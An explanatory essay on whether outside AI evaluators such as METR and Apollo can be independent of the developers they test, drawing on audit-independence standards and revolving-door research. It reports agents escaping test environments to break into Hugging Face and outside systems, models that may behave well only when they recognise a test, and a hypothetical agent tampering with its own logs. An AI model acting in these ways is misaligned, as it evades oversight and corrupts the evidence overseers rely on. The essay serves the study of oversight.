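# Can AI evaluators be independent of developers whose researchers, data and methods they share?

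## Who evaluates AI systems from outside the companies that build them?

In third-party evaluation of AI, an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer tests an AI system or reviews the developer's safety practices. Developers here are companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test their own models before release and publish some of the results. Outsiders repeat, extend or criticise that work. Since about 2022, a small field of these outside evaluators has developed, including research nonprofits, start-ups, a consulting firm, government institutes and a few university groups. Many of the people in it used to work for the developers, much of the evidence they study comes from the developers, and their tests often resemble the developers' own. In late 2026, legislators, developers and the evaluators themselves were all trying to work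 out whether an evaluator in that position can still be independent.

### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test or investigation of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers usually give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. Some evaluations look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or at biology that might help someone build a weapon. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. Developers may respond to the results by adding safeguards or postponing a release. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score at the end, is only one part of an evaluation. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, holds that a real evaluation also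 requires defining a scope, choosing methods, and analysing and reporting the results. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from the policy nonprofit Fathom, sets out her view and adds that the field has standardised none of these steps.

An audit checks a system or a company against stated criteria and ends in a conclusion that others may rely on, as investors rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts. Financial auditors test against published accounting principles, but Fathom reports that AI evaluators usually work out the criteria with the client for each engagement. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, argued in its founding framework that a credible audit depends on deep, secure access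 to non-public information. By that standard, most outside work so far falls short of an audit.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the best-known evaluator, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, where it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. When some people took METR for an auditor, it replied that it had audited neither model and that the work had been an informal pilot of what an audit might involve, or a research collaboration. A non-disclosure agreement covered all the work, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to report its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to release. The testers did not certify GPT-4 as safe. According to OpenAI, they could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks) and never had the version that was eventually released,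 which was better at solving problems and could handle longer inputs.

### Testing, reviewing, investigating

The word "evaluation" also covers jobs that differ a good deal in what the evaluator needs from the developer.

The most familiar job is testing models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risk, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. The tests covered expert biological knowledge and longer practical tasks, such as designing proteins and reproducing published biological AI tools. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scores higher than any previously tested model on three of the four knowledge benchmarks. A "railfree" variant, presumably one with safeguards removed, also found a way past some systems for screening synthetic DNA orders, although SecureBio judged that a malicious actor would find the method inconvenient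 in practice. An evaluator doing this kind of work needs access to the model, but not necessarily for long. SecureBio had access to the earlier GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off.

An evaluator reviewing a risk report starts from an argument that the developer has already written. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. The report covered the danger that the model might act against its developer's intentions. METR (2026) agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk of such actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but had reservations about the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour might have missed problems because the model could tell that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that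 those tests had missed. METR also said that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is some evidence of low risk, but it is unrelated to the quality of Anthropic's argument.

A review like this can find weaknesses in someone else's case without making its own. In the same months, METR tried the more ambitious task of making its own case. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

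Outsiders also investigate incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI reading records of what the agents had done and questioning researchers who knew the case. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answers seven agreed questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned remedies would be effective. Outsiders with access to a model can run new tests on it, but they can't rerun an incident,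 and the record of this one was on OpenAI's systems.

### The evaluators and their size

The outside evaluators named most often are small research groups, most of them nonprofits. METR measures what AI agents can do and, more recently, whether they might take actions that no human intended. Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Transluce is looking for gaps in the tests that OpenAI applies to its models' behaviour late in training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the Apollo and Transluce assignments, which come from agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026. SecureBio covers biology, and Redwood Research focuses on the danger that people lose control of AI systems.

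Commercial firms do some of the same work and some that is closer to product testing. Vals AI builds benchmarks of how well models perform tasks in particular industries. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking abilities. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists it as an outside tester, along with METR and Apollo, under its former name, Pattern Labs. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, and its researchers are to do this at OpenAI during training runs. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own research staff, though Goodfire will also publish them. The job is therefore partly evaluation and partly technical help. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is to test safeguards at Anthropic and assess whether the models behave in line with human values.

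The two most important government institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI has voluntary agreements with both, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CAISI evaluates AI systems for the federal government, largely for risks to national security. It too depends on developers' consent, as Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. UK AISI (2026) reports that an international network it belongs to has finished its first best-practice document, which is meant for third-party evaluators.

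University groups contribute methods more often than they test unreleased models. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon, proposes a procedure for examining both how an organisation designs and deploys an AI system and what outcomes the system produces. The categories of evaluator overlap, however. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, the research organisation GovAI and Stanford wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for how developers should report the results of chemical and biological tests.

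Outside evaluation is very small compared with the industry it examines. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC (2026). Vals AI grew from eight people to roughly 30 over the year. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will occupy six people for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi. The leading developers, by contrast, employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Accenture is a very large company, but its size comes from consulting.

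More money would not close the gap quickly. METR had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, yet its founder, Beth Barnes, said it lacked talent, in remarks repeated in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Hatheway asserts that most of the researchers capable of evaluating the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them. She gives no head count, and a good one seems hard to produce, but the staff numbers make her claim easy to believe. An evaluator that needs an expert will therefore often end up hiring from a developer.

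### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer says its new coding agent does not tamper with the records of its own work, and asks a nonprofit with thirty staff to check that claim.

The nonprofit gives the job to a researcher who left the developer's safety team two years earlier. She is the obvious choice because she knows how the company keeps its logs, what to ask for and whom to ask. But she also learned what tampering looks like from the colleagues whose claim she is now checking, and she may hope to work with them again. She is therefore the first link between the two organizations, and that link exists before she has seen any evidence.

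The developer sends the evaluator 300 logs out of several hundred thousand, which its staff picked by searching for commands that alter records. The search is sensible, and she would probably have written the same one, but it would miss an agent that tampered with records in a way it does not cover. She reads all 300 logs carefully and finds four attempts at tampering, all of which the developer had already flagged. She relies on the developer's data, and careful reading cannot make up for that, because any logs that would change her conclusion are still at the company.

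An outside evaluator wants evidence beyond the logs, so she runs a set of staged tasks in which tampering would be the easy way to succeed. The developer uses the same set because it is the best one available. The agent behaves well, as it did for the developer. It may be honest, or it may have behaved well both times because the tasks look artificial and it recognised them as a test. Because they share a method, she can't tell which explanation is right any better than the developer could.

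She reports finding no serious tampering beyond what the developer had disclosed. Everything in her report is true, and nobody has acted in bad faith. But a reader who treats her finding and the developer's as independent evidence will overestimate how strong the evidence is. The overlaps also reinforce one another. Someone with different training might have asked for different logs, and those logs might have shown a kind of tampering that the staged tasks never gave the agent a chance to attempt. On the other hand, someone unfamiliar with the company might not have known that the logs existed, and a test the nonprofit wrote in a hurry might have been worse than the one it borrowed.

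Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before she founded METR. METR's *Beth Barnes* records that her work at OpenAI included checking code models for misaligned behaviour before release. She told TIME that she left partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, and partly because, as one of the company's more openly critical employees, she expected to be more effective outside. Her case suggests that having worked for a developer does not determine whether an evaluator will favour it or criticise it.

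In the Hugging Face investigation, the first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search that OpenAI had run for signs of intrusion. OpenAI later supplied a more or less overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by whether an agent had used the message board where the attack developed. Wijk and colleagues say they substantially revised their report as the evidence grew, so the choice of logs mattered, and in this case OpenAI agreed to widen it. The investigators had too much material to read by hand and delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors but not lying, and warned that they might have missed instances of either. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also recommends how outsiders should design tests.

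### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Few people outside the field had reason to care who evaluates AI systems until the summer of 2026. That changed with the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's later disclosure that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR was called on in both cases. In July, according to MINT Lab, Illinois passed a law that will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from 2028. In September Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring outside evaluators into their companies, and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that called for an independent external auditor or evaluator. Within about two months, CNBC observed, a quiet part of the industry had become what was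 expected to rescue it, but nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they would be allowed to see or whom they would report to.

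## What does it mean for an evaluator to be independent?

Accountants probably have the most developed answer to this question, because investors rely on auditors' opinions while the companies under audit pay for them. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) separates independence in fact from independence in appearance in its international code of ethics. An auditor is independent in fact (IESBA's term is "independence of mind") when the company under audit does not influence the auditor's judgement, and independent in appearance when an informed outsider would have no good reason to doubt that judgement.

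### Fact and appearance

Independence in fact is a state of mind, which makes it very hard to regulate. A researcher who used to work for a developer may write a harsher report about it than a stranger would, while someone with no past ties to the developer may soften a finding because she hopes to be asked back. Outsiders can't observe either of these things. People also judge their own biases badly, so an evaluator's sincere assurance that nothing influenced her is weak evidence. Rules about independence therefore mostly cover visible ties, such as shares, contracts and jobs.

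An evaluator needs to appear independent because the public cannot check conclusions she bases on confidential logs. If informed readers have good reason to discount those conclusions, her work does them little good, however scrupulous she was. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that when evaluators work inside a developer, too much developer control over their notes and records could damage either their independence or the credibility of that independence.

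The appearance test uses an "informed outsider" to exclude suspicions that rest on ignorance or hostility, but in AI it isn't obvious which suspicions those are. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Evaluators can have ties to the movement without having ties to a developer, and any resulting bias might well be towards alarm. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the ties do reach the industry, because billionaires, their foundations and staff moves connect members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, to AI companies. Such connections can't show that any particular report was wrong, but they are what the appearance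 test is meant to assess.

### Five threats to an evaluator's judgement

IESBA's code groups the threats that can compromise an auditor into five categories: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Each has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

Self-interest is the plainest threat to an evaluator's independence. Auditors stand to gain or lose something, usually money, depending on what they report. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. An evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to give the company a favorable report.

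Self-review occurs when auditors judge their own work. Goodfire is to work on OpenAI's models during training. If OpenAI changed a training run on Goodfire's advice and then asked Goodfire whether the finished model was safe, Goodfire would be judging its own work. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the job as OpenAI has described it would allow it.

An auditor who promotes a client's position too vigorously faces the advocacy threat. An AI evaluator might appear beside a developer at a legislative hearing and say that, based on her tests, a proposed rule is unnecessary. If her next tests suggested the rule was needed, the result would embarrass both her and the developer. IESBA had advocacy for the client in mind, but AI evaluators can also commit themselves publicly to a cause. Someone who has warned for years about a particular danger may find it awkward to report that a model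 doesn't pose it.

Familiarity comes from a long or close relationship, which can make an auditor too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several METR reviews of the company's risk reports over the past year and says Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. Each review presumably makes the next one quicker and better informed, but it also makes the reviewers more used to Anthropic's way of arguing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators to limit this, but rotation requires other competent people, and such a small field may not have enough of them.

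Intimidation covers any pressure that deters an auditor from acting objectively, including pressure that the auditor only perceives. In AI evaluation, the obvious source of this pressure is developers' control over access. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies, and Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. A developer can exert pressure without making threats by not inviting an evaluator back, and this works just as well on a nonprofit that takes no fee. Refusing developers' money therefore addresses one form of self-interest but not this pressure.

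Evaluators differ in how much they depend on developers. When Buck, of Redwood Research, posted notes on third-party risk assessment on the forum LessWrong, a reader compared assessors to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about Enron because Enron was too big a client to lose. Redwood replied that it mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, and losing them would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence. Losing them could threaten the existence of an organisation whose main product is tests of unreleased models.

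### Discovering a fault and reporting it

The list of threats gives no way of weighing independence against competence. An evaluator with no ties at all may also have no idea where to look. The economist Linda DeAngelo put both considerations into one definition in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). For her, the quality of an audit is the probability, as the market assesses it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it:

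quality = probability of discovering a fault × probability of reporting it once discovered

The first factor depends on the auditor's skill, effort and procedures. DeAngelo treated the second as the measure of independence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a well-informed AI evaluator with close ties to a developer would discover a serious fault 80 per cent of the time but report it plainly in only half of those cases. She would then discover and report the fault 40 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.5). A distant evaluator who knows much less about the company's systems might discover it only 40 per cent of the time but report it in 95 per cent of those cases, which gives nearly the same result, 38 per cent (0.4 × 0.95). If a guaranteed right to publish, or some other change in the arrangements, raised the first evaluator's reporting rate to 80 per cent, she would discover and report the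 fault 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

The distant evaluator cannot gain as much by reporting more of what she finds. Even if she reported everything, she would only reach 0.40, so greater distance would help her very little, while greater knowledge would help her a lot. With other numbers the tied evaluator could easily do worse than the distant one, and nobody has measured these probabilities for any actual AI evaluator. But because the two factors multiply, improving either one helps more when the other is high.

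The phrase "as the market assesses it" means that appearance matters too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of systems have a serious fault and that evaluators never raise false alarms. If an evaluator would discover 80 per cent of faults and report every one, a clean report from her lowers the chance of a fault to about 8 per cent. A clean report from the tied evaluator, with her score of 0.40, lowers it only to about 20 per cent. Readers who know the tied evaluator's skill but not her ties will put the chance at about 8 per cent. Disclosing the ties would let readers correct that estimate, though it would not make her more candid.

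DeAngelo's formula leaves out false alarms, so an evaluator who declared every system faulty would get a perfect score. If 10 of 100 systems have a serious fault, an evaluator who scores 0.64 catches about six of them. If she also reports a fault in one in ten of the sound systems, she raises nine false alarms, and most of her warnings are wrong. Developers worry about false alarms, and everyone else should too, because people stop listening to warnings that are usually wrong.

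The formula also makes it easy to overlook that ties may affect discovery as well as reporting. An evaluator who trained alongside the developer's staff may look in the same places as they do and find the same things convincing. If this lowers the tied evaluator's chance of discovery from 0.8 to 0.6, her score falls to 0.30, clearly below the distant evaluator's. Better publication rights then raise her score only to 0.48, because they can't make her report a fault she hasn't noticed.

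An evaluator can report a fault but play it down, for example by putting it in an appendix or by calling a risk "very low" when "low" would be fairer. Pressure from a developer seems more likely to affect choices like these than to make an evaluator suppress a finding outright, and these choices are much harder for outsiders to detect.

DeAngelo used her definition to argue that large audit firms are likely to do better work. A firm with many clients has more to lose if it gets a reputation for covering up for one of them. This argument applies poorly to AI because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so no evaluator can have dozens of such clients.

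### Which ties the current standards rule out

Evaluators most often invoke AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular ties, such as staff on the evaluation who also work for the developer or a direct competitor. Most ties short of control therefore need only be disclosed. The Forum's open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, is stricter about evaluators who work inside companies.

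Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the checklist for its omissions. Its employment question covers only the present, so an evaluator who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period, and PNAS counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job while the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. His link for this goes to METR's own disclosures, so METR apparently told readers about the talks anyway. That is to METR's credit, and it shows that the general duty to disclose can cover more than the checklist does. But a less careful evaluator could complete the checklist truthfully without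 disclosing such talks.

He also notes that the ban on control covers only the company under evaluation. A rival could control the evaluator as long as the disclosures named it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. It is not public whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any say in how Goodfire works. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat ties to a competitor as relevant when they write clinical guidelines, so an expert with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

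*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes tighter rules, though the proposal binds nobody. Lead auditors could not hold shares in the company they audit, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers in either direction. Audit firms would have to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. Payment could not depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues concede that this alone is not enough, because an auditor might still believe that future work depends on a favourable result. Several of them work for evaluators that the rules would bind, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, though the field is so small that probably few others could have written the rules.

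The same paper says that an audit firm should avoid "material" dependence on the revenue from any single client. It applies the appearance test here too, so revenue is material when it could reasonably be seen as threatening the auditor's independence. Other professions typically set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. The paper sets no figure for AI, because there are so few leading developers that an evaluator might be unable to stay below either threshold. Four clients of equal size, for example, would each supply 25 per cent of an evaluator's fees. An evaluator that also tested ordinary business software could meet the limit more easily, so a strict threshold would favour large general firms over small specialist ones.

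ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for bodies that inspect things such as lifts, boilers and pressure vessels. Its 2012 edition classifies these bodies by their relationship to whoever makes or uses the items they inspect. A Type A body is a third party. It may not design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, and it may not share ownership or management with a company that does. A Type B body is a separate, identifiable unit that inspects only for its own parent organisation. A Type C body belongs to an organisation that makes or uses such items and may also inspect for others, provided that no one inspects an item they designed.

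METR would presumably count as Type A, and a developer's internal testing team as Type B if the company kept it distinct enough. Brundage and colleagues would not call that team independent. A security company that sold safeguards for AI models and also tested them would be Type C, and so might Goodfire if its advice began to shape the models it assesses. The ISO types usefully name arrangements that fall short of full separation, whereas most writing on AI evaluation calls an evaluator either independent or not.

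| Tie | AEF-1 | Brundage and colleagues | ISO/IEC 17020, Type A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control by the developer | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Pay that depends on the findings | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Shares in the developer | Disclosure | Ban for lead auditors, disclosure for others | No specific rule for staff; a risk to manage |
| Heavy reliance on one client | Disclosure | Ban if material; no figure | No figure; a risk to manage |
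| Recent job at the developer | General duty to disclose | Waiting period | A risk to manage |
| A competitor's stake in the evaluator | Disclosure | General duty to disclose financial ties | A risk to manage |
| Same training, tests or evidence as the developer | Outside the conflict rules | Outside the conflict rules | Outside the conflict rules |

The bottom row is the difficult case. Suppose the imaginary researcher who checked her old employer's coding agent holds no shares in the company and earns a fixed salary. She can clearly answer no to the AEF-1 employment question, and a nonprofit like hers could qualify as Type A. Under the proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the result would depend on the length of the waiting period. None of these rules would address the overlap in logs and tests that weakened her finding, because they were written to deal with motives and not with an honest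 evaluator who sees only what the developer saw.

### What published evaluations disclose

Evaluation reports have usually given readers very little information, even about the ties that the standards do cover. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on advanced AI systems, some by developers and some by outsiders, and gave each report 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it covered each of nine items. The "integrity" item, which was about how auditors were chosen and paid, had the lowest average, at 0.15 out of 2. Seventeen reports scored 0 on it and three scored 1.

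Twelve of the 20 reports gave some details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described the evaluators' background, which would include any former job at the developer. All three were developers' own papers, one from Cohere and two from Google. The seven reports by Apollo, METR and the UK institute all scored zero.

These scores measure what a report mentions, so a zero is not evidence that a conflict existed. The sample is small, the team chose it by hand, and selection and pay are only part of what a full declaration of conflicts would cover. The reports also predate AEF-1. METR's 2026 assessments include the AEF-1 checklist, and repeating the exercise today would probably produce better scores. Earlier literature on AI audits and evaluations often neglected selection and pay too. Staufer and colleagues also scored the recommendations in 25 of these works, and 14 mentioned neither.

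### Independent in which respect?

Disclosure forms treat independence as something an evaluator either has or has compromised. The LessWrong notes suggest a different picture, although they don't list independence as a dimension. Buck separates evaluators who generate facts, for example by running a test, from those who analyse existing evidence. He also asks whether a report's conclusion rests on private facts that readers never see. He calls relying on such facts "evidence-laundering", but doesn't mean it as an insult.

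Sorting projects this way shows that they depend on developers for quite different things. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report relied on confidential material, so readers had to trust METR's judgement of it. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also analyses existing evidence, but it doesn't rely on confidential material from developers, so sceptical readers can check it. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the evaluator produces new evidence and may withhold some of its own methods, but the developer still has to provide the model. An evaluator can therefore be free to publish but unable to choose its evidence, or have excellent access that the developer can end at short notice.

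*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) goes further and argues that independence is a property of the arrangements around an evaluation more than of the evaluator. Its questions include who defines the harms and the scoring, who controls computing power, funding and access to models, how long the access lasts, and whether participants can publish, replicate and continue the work. It applies them to Kenya's part in an international joint testing exercise. Kenya had access only through the exercise, and the public record gives no terms for renewing that access. Even a Kenyan evaluator with no ties to a developer could not have continued the work alone. Kalkar and colleagues similarly conclude that the developer controls the terms of a commercial evaluation, whether it invites or pays the evaluator.

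Greater independence in one respect can leave an evaluator with less information. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers from public information, needed nothing from the companies, and it initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed so little. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind, who could see the company's actual security, then found the ratings less credible. But if the raters had instead made their best guess, a developer with something to hide would have done better by staying silent. Brundage and colleagues take the harsher view that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. This keeps up the pressure to disclose, but the resulting grade reflects the company's openness as well as its safety.

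## Does it matter that evaluators and developers draw on the same researchers?

Outsiders who doubt an evaluator's independence usually start with where its staff used to work. Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before leading the project that became METR, and Paul Christiano, who headed the centre where that project began, also came from OpenAI. According to *Revelan quiénes integran METR*, a news report by Argentina's El Destape, METR's staff now includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AVERI's founder came from OpenAI, and government institutes have recruited senior people from the same companies.

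People also leave evaluation organizations for companies. The METR evaluator whom Bak-Coleman wrote about was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, and two of Apollo's co-founders have gone to Goodfire. There doesn't seem to be a good count of moves in either direction, so it is hard to tell how typical these examples are.

The overlap includes social ties and shared offices as well as former jobs. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a disclosure in which METR says that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Sharing a building makes ordinary discretion harder. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR warns its staff about putting sensitive information in the names of calendar events,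 which appear on the displays for booking meeting rooms. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) about this kind of social entanglement and about a monoculture of views among assessors.

### How a personal tie could change a finding

Critics tend to use the term "revolving door" for four things that would each bias an evaluator in a different way: a possible job at a developer, shares in it, friendships with its staff and a shared outlook. A rule that deals with one may do nothing about the others.

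An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. She also has a reason to impress it, and a safety team may be most impressed by someone who finds a flaw that its own people missed. Which reason is stronger probably depends on whether she would be hired by researchers who read her report closely or by executives who remember the headlines. METR reduces the incentive to move to a developer by offering base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but as a nonprofit it has no shares to offer. Many evaluators are also early in their careers, and the four METR researchers whom TIME met in 2024 were all in their twenties.

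Shares are a cruder incentive. Suppose a researcher leaves a developer with $2 million of its stock and later leads an outside review of its newest model. If a damning report took 5 per cent off the company's value, she would lose $100,000. Even if she thought the chance of that was only one in ten, publishing would cost her $10,000 on average. Shares in a rival would give her the opposite incentive. She may not be able to sell quickly, because unlisted companies usually limit when former staff can sell their shares.

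OpenAI once placed tighter restrictions on departing staff. Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported for Vox that those who refused to sign a lasting promise not to criticise the company risked losing equity they had already earned. After the article, OpenAI said it would drop the promise and would not take back anyone's vested equity. While the promise was in force, nobody who had signed it could have published an honest but unfavourable review of OpenAI without breaking it.

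Friendship may affect how much an evaluator trusts what she hears. If she knows the author of a safety argument, she may read an ambiguous passage generously, or accept a spoken explanation that she would have asked a stranger to put in writing. But a developer's employee who is worried about a model may also tell an old friend long before he would tell an unfamiliar auditor, so an evaluator with no friends in the industry would miss some of the best leads.

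Shared beliefs can distort an evaluation even when the evaluator has nothing to gain. Many evaluators and many of the developers' safety researchers learned from the same people to worry about the same few dangers, chiefly loss of control and catastrophic misuse. They may therefore overlook the same risks, and disclosing their financial interests wouldn't reveal this. Kalkar and colleagues fear "ideological capture" of the field as well as capture by industry. They want evaluators to examine how organisations use AI in particular settings too, such as screening job applicants. Two of the four researchers work for Humane Intelligence, which could gain from a broader market for evaluations, but their point holds regardless.

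### Bias without bad faith

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues described how conflicts of interest corrupt well-meaning people, a process they called "moral seduction" (*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, 2006). On their account, an auditor makes many small judgement calls and seldom faces a plain choice between honesty and a client's money. Her interests affect how she sees the evidence before she begins to weigh it. She can defend each call, but each lenient one makes the next easier, because being strict now would mean admitting that she was lax before. She may become much more lenient over time and still sincerely deny that anything influenced her.

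Two of the same researchers had already described a supporting experiment in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002). In it, professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside party that did business with it. The first group was about 30 per cent more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules. The auditors had no real client to please, so imagining the relationship seems to have been enough to affect their judgement.

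If this is right, bias will do the most harm where the evidence is ambiguous, and the evidence about whether an AI agent might one day act against its developer is very ambiguous.

### Factory auditors, credit analysts and bank regulators

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined such ties in another profession, using nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Audit teams reported fewer violations when one of their members had audited the same factory before. A factory may have improved since the last visit, so the informative comparison is between returning and new auditors at factories with similar histories. Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations. A brand that replaced a familiar auditor with a novice could therefore find no more violations than before.

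The best evidence on how the prospect of a future job affects evaluators' judgment comes from credit rating agencies, whose analysts often go to work for firms they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not of other firms, which makes it unlikely that they were simply generous raters.

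Kempf (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Job Rating Game*, which follows the careers of Moody's analysts who rated securitised debt. Investment banks often hired these analysts. Better prospects of a job outside the agency were associated with more accurate ratings, probably because analysts who want to be noticed have to be good at the work.

These two results are compatible. An analyst might rate most securities carefully to build her reputation and still be lenient toward the one firm she is about to join. A credit analyst can build that reputation on dozens of firms that will never employ her, whereas an evaluator of the most advanced AI models works on only a handful of developers. Any of them might make her an offer, so the pattern that Cornaggia and colleagues found seems the more worrying precedent for AI.

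*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses published CVs to trace the careers of US bank regulators. More regulators left for the industry when enforcement was intense, whereas one would expect more to leave when it was slack if they were trading leniency for jobs. The study favours a "schooling" explanation, in which banks pay for people who understand the rules, so regulators benefit when the rules are complicated. AI evaluators might similarly come to prefer elaborate tests that few others can run. But because the study tracks flows of staff, it can't rule out that some regulators were lenient towards a particular bank. It also found that regulators, especially the better educated, were staying for shorter periods, and that more left when the industry was booming, as the AI industry is now.

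The four studies give good reason to worry about an evaluator who is negotiating a job or returning to a familiar client. None of them isolates the effect of having once worked for the developer, which is the tie people mention most often in AI, so they provide much less evidence about someone who left a company years ago, perhaps on bad terms.

### METR's conflict-of-interest policy in practice

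METR summarises its conflict-of-interest policy as mitigating conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments. It takes no money from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. As worded, this last rule covers current employees, so someone who had left with a fortune in shares could apparently still donate.

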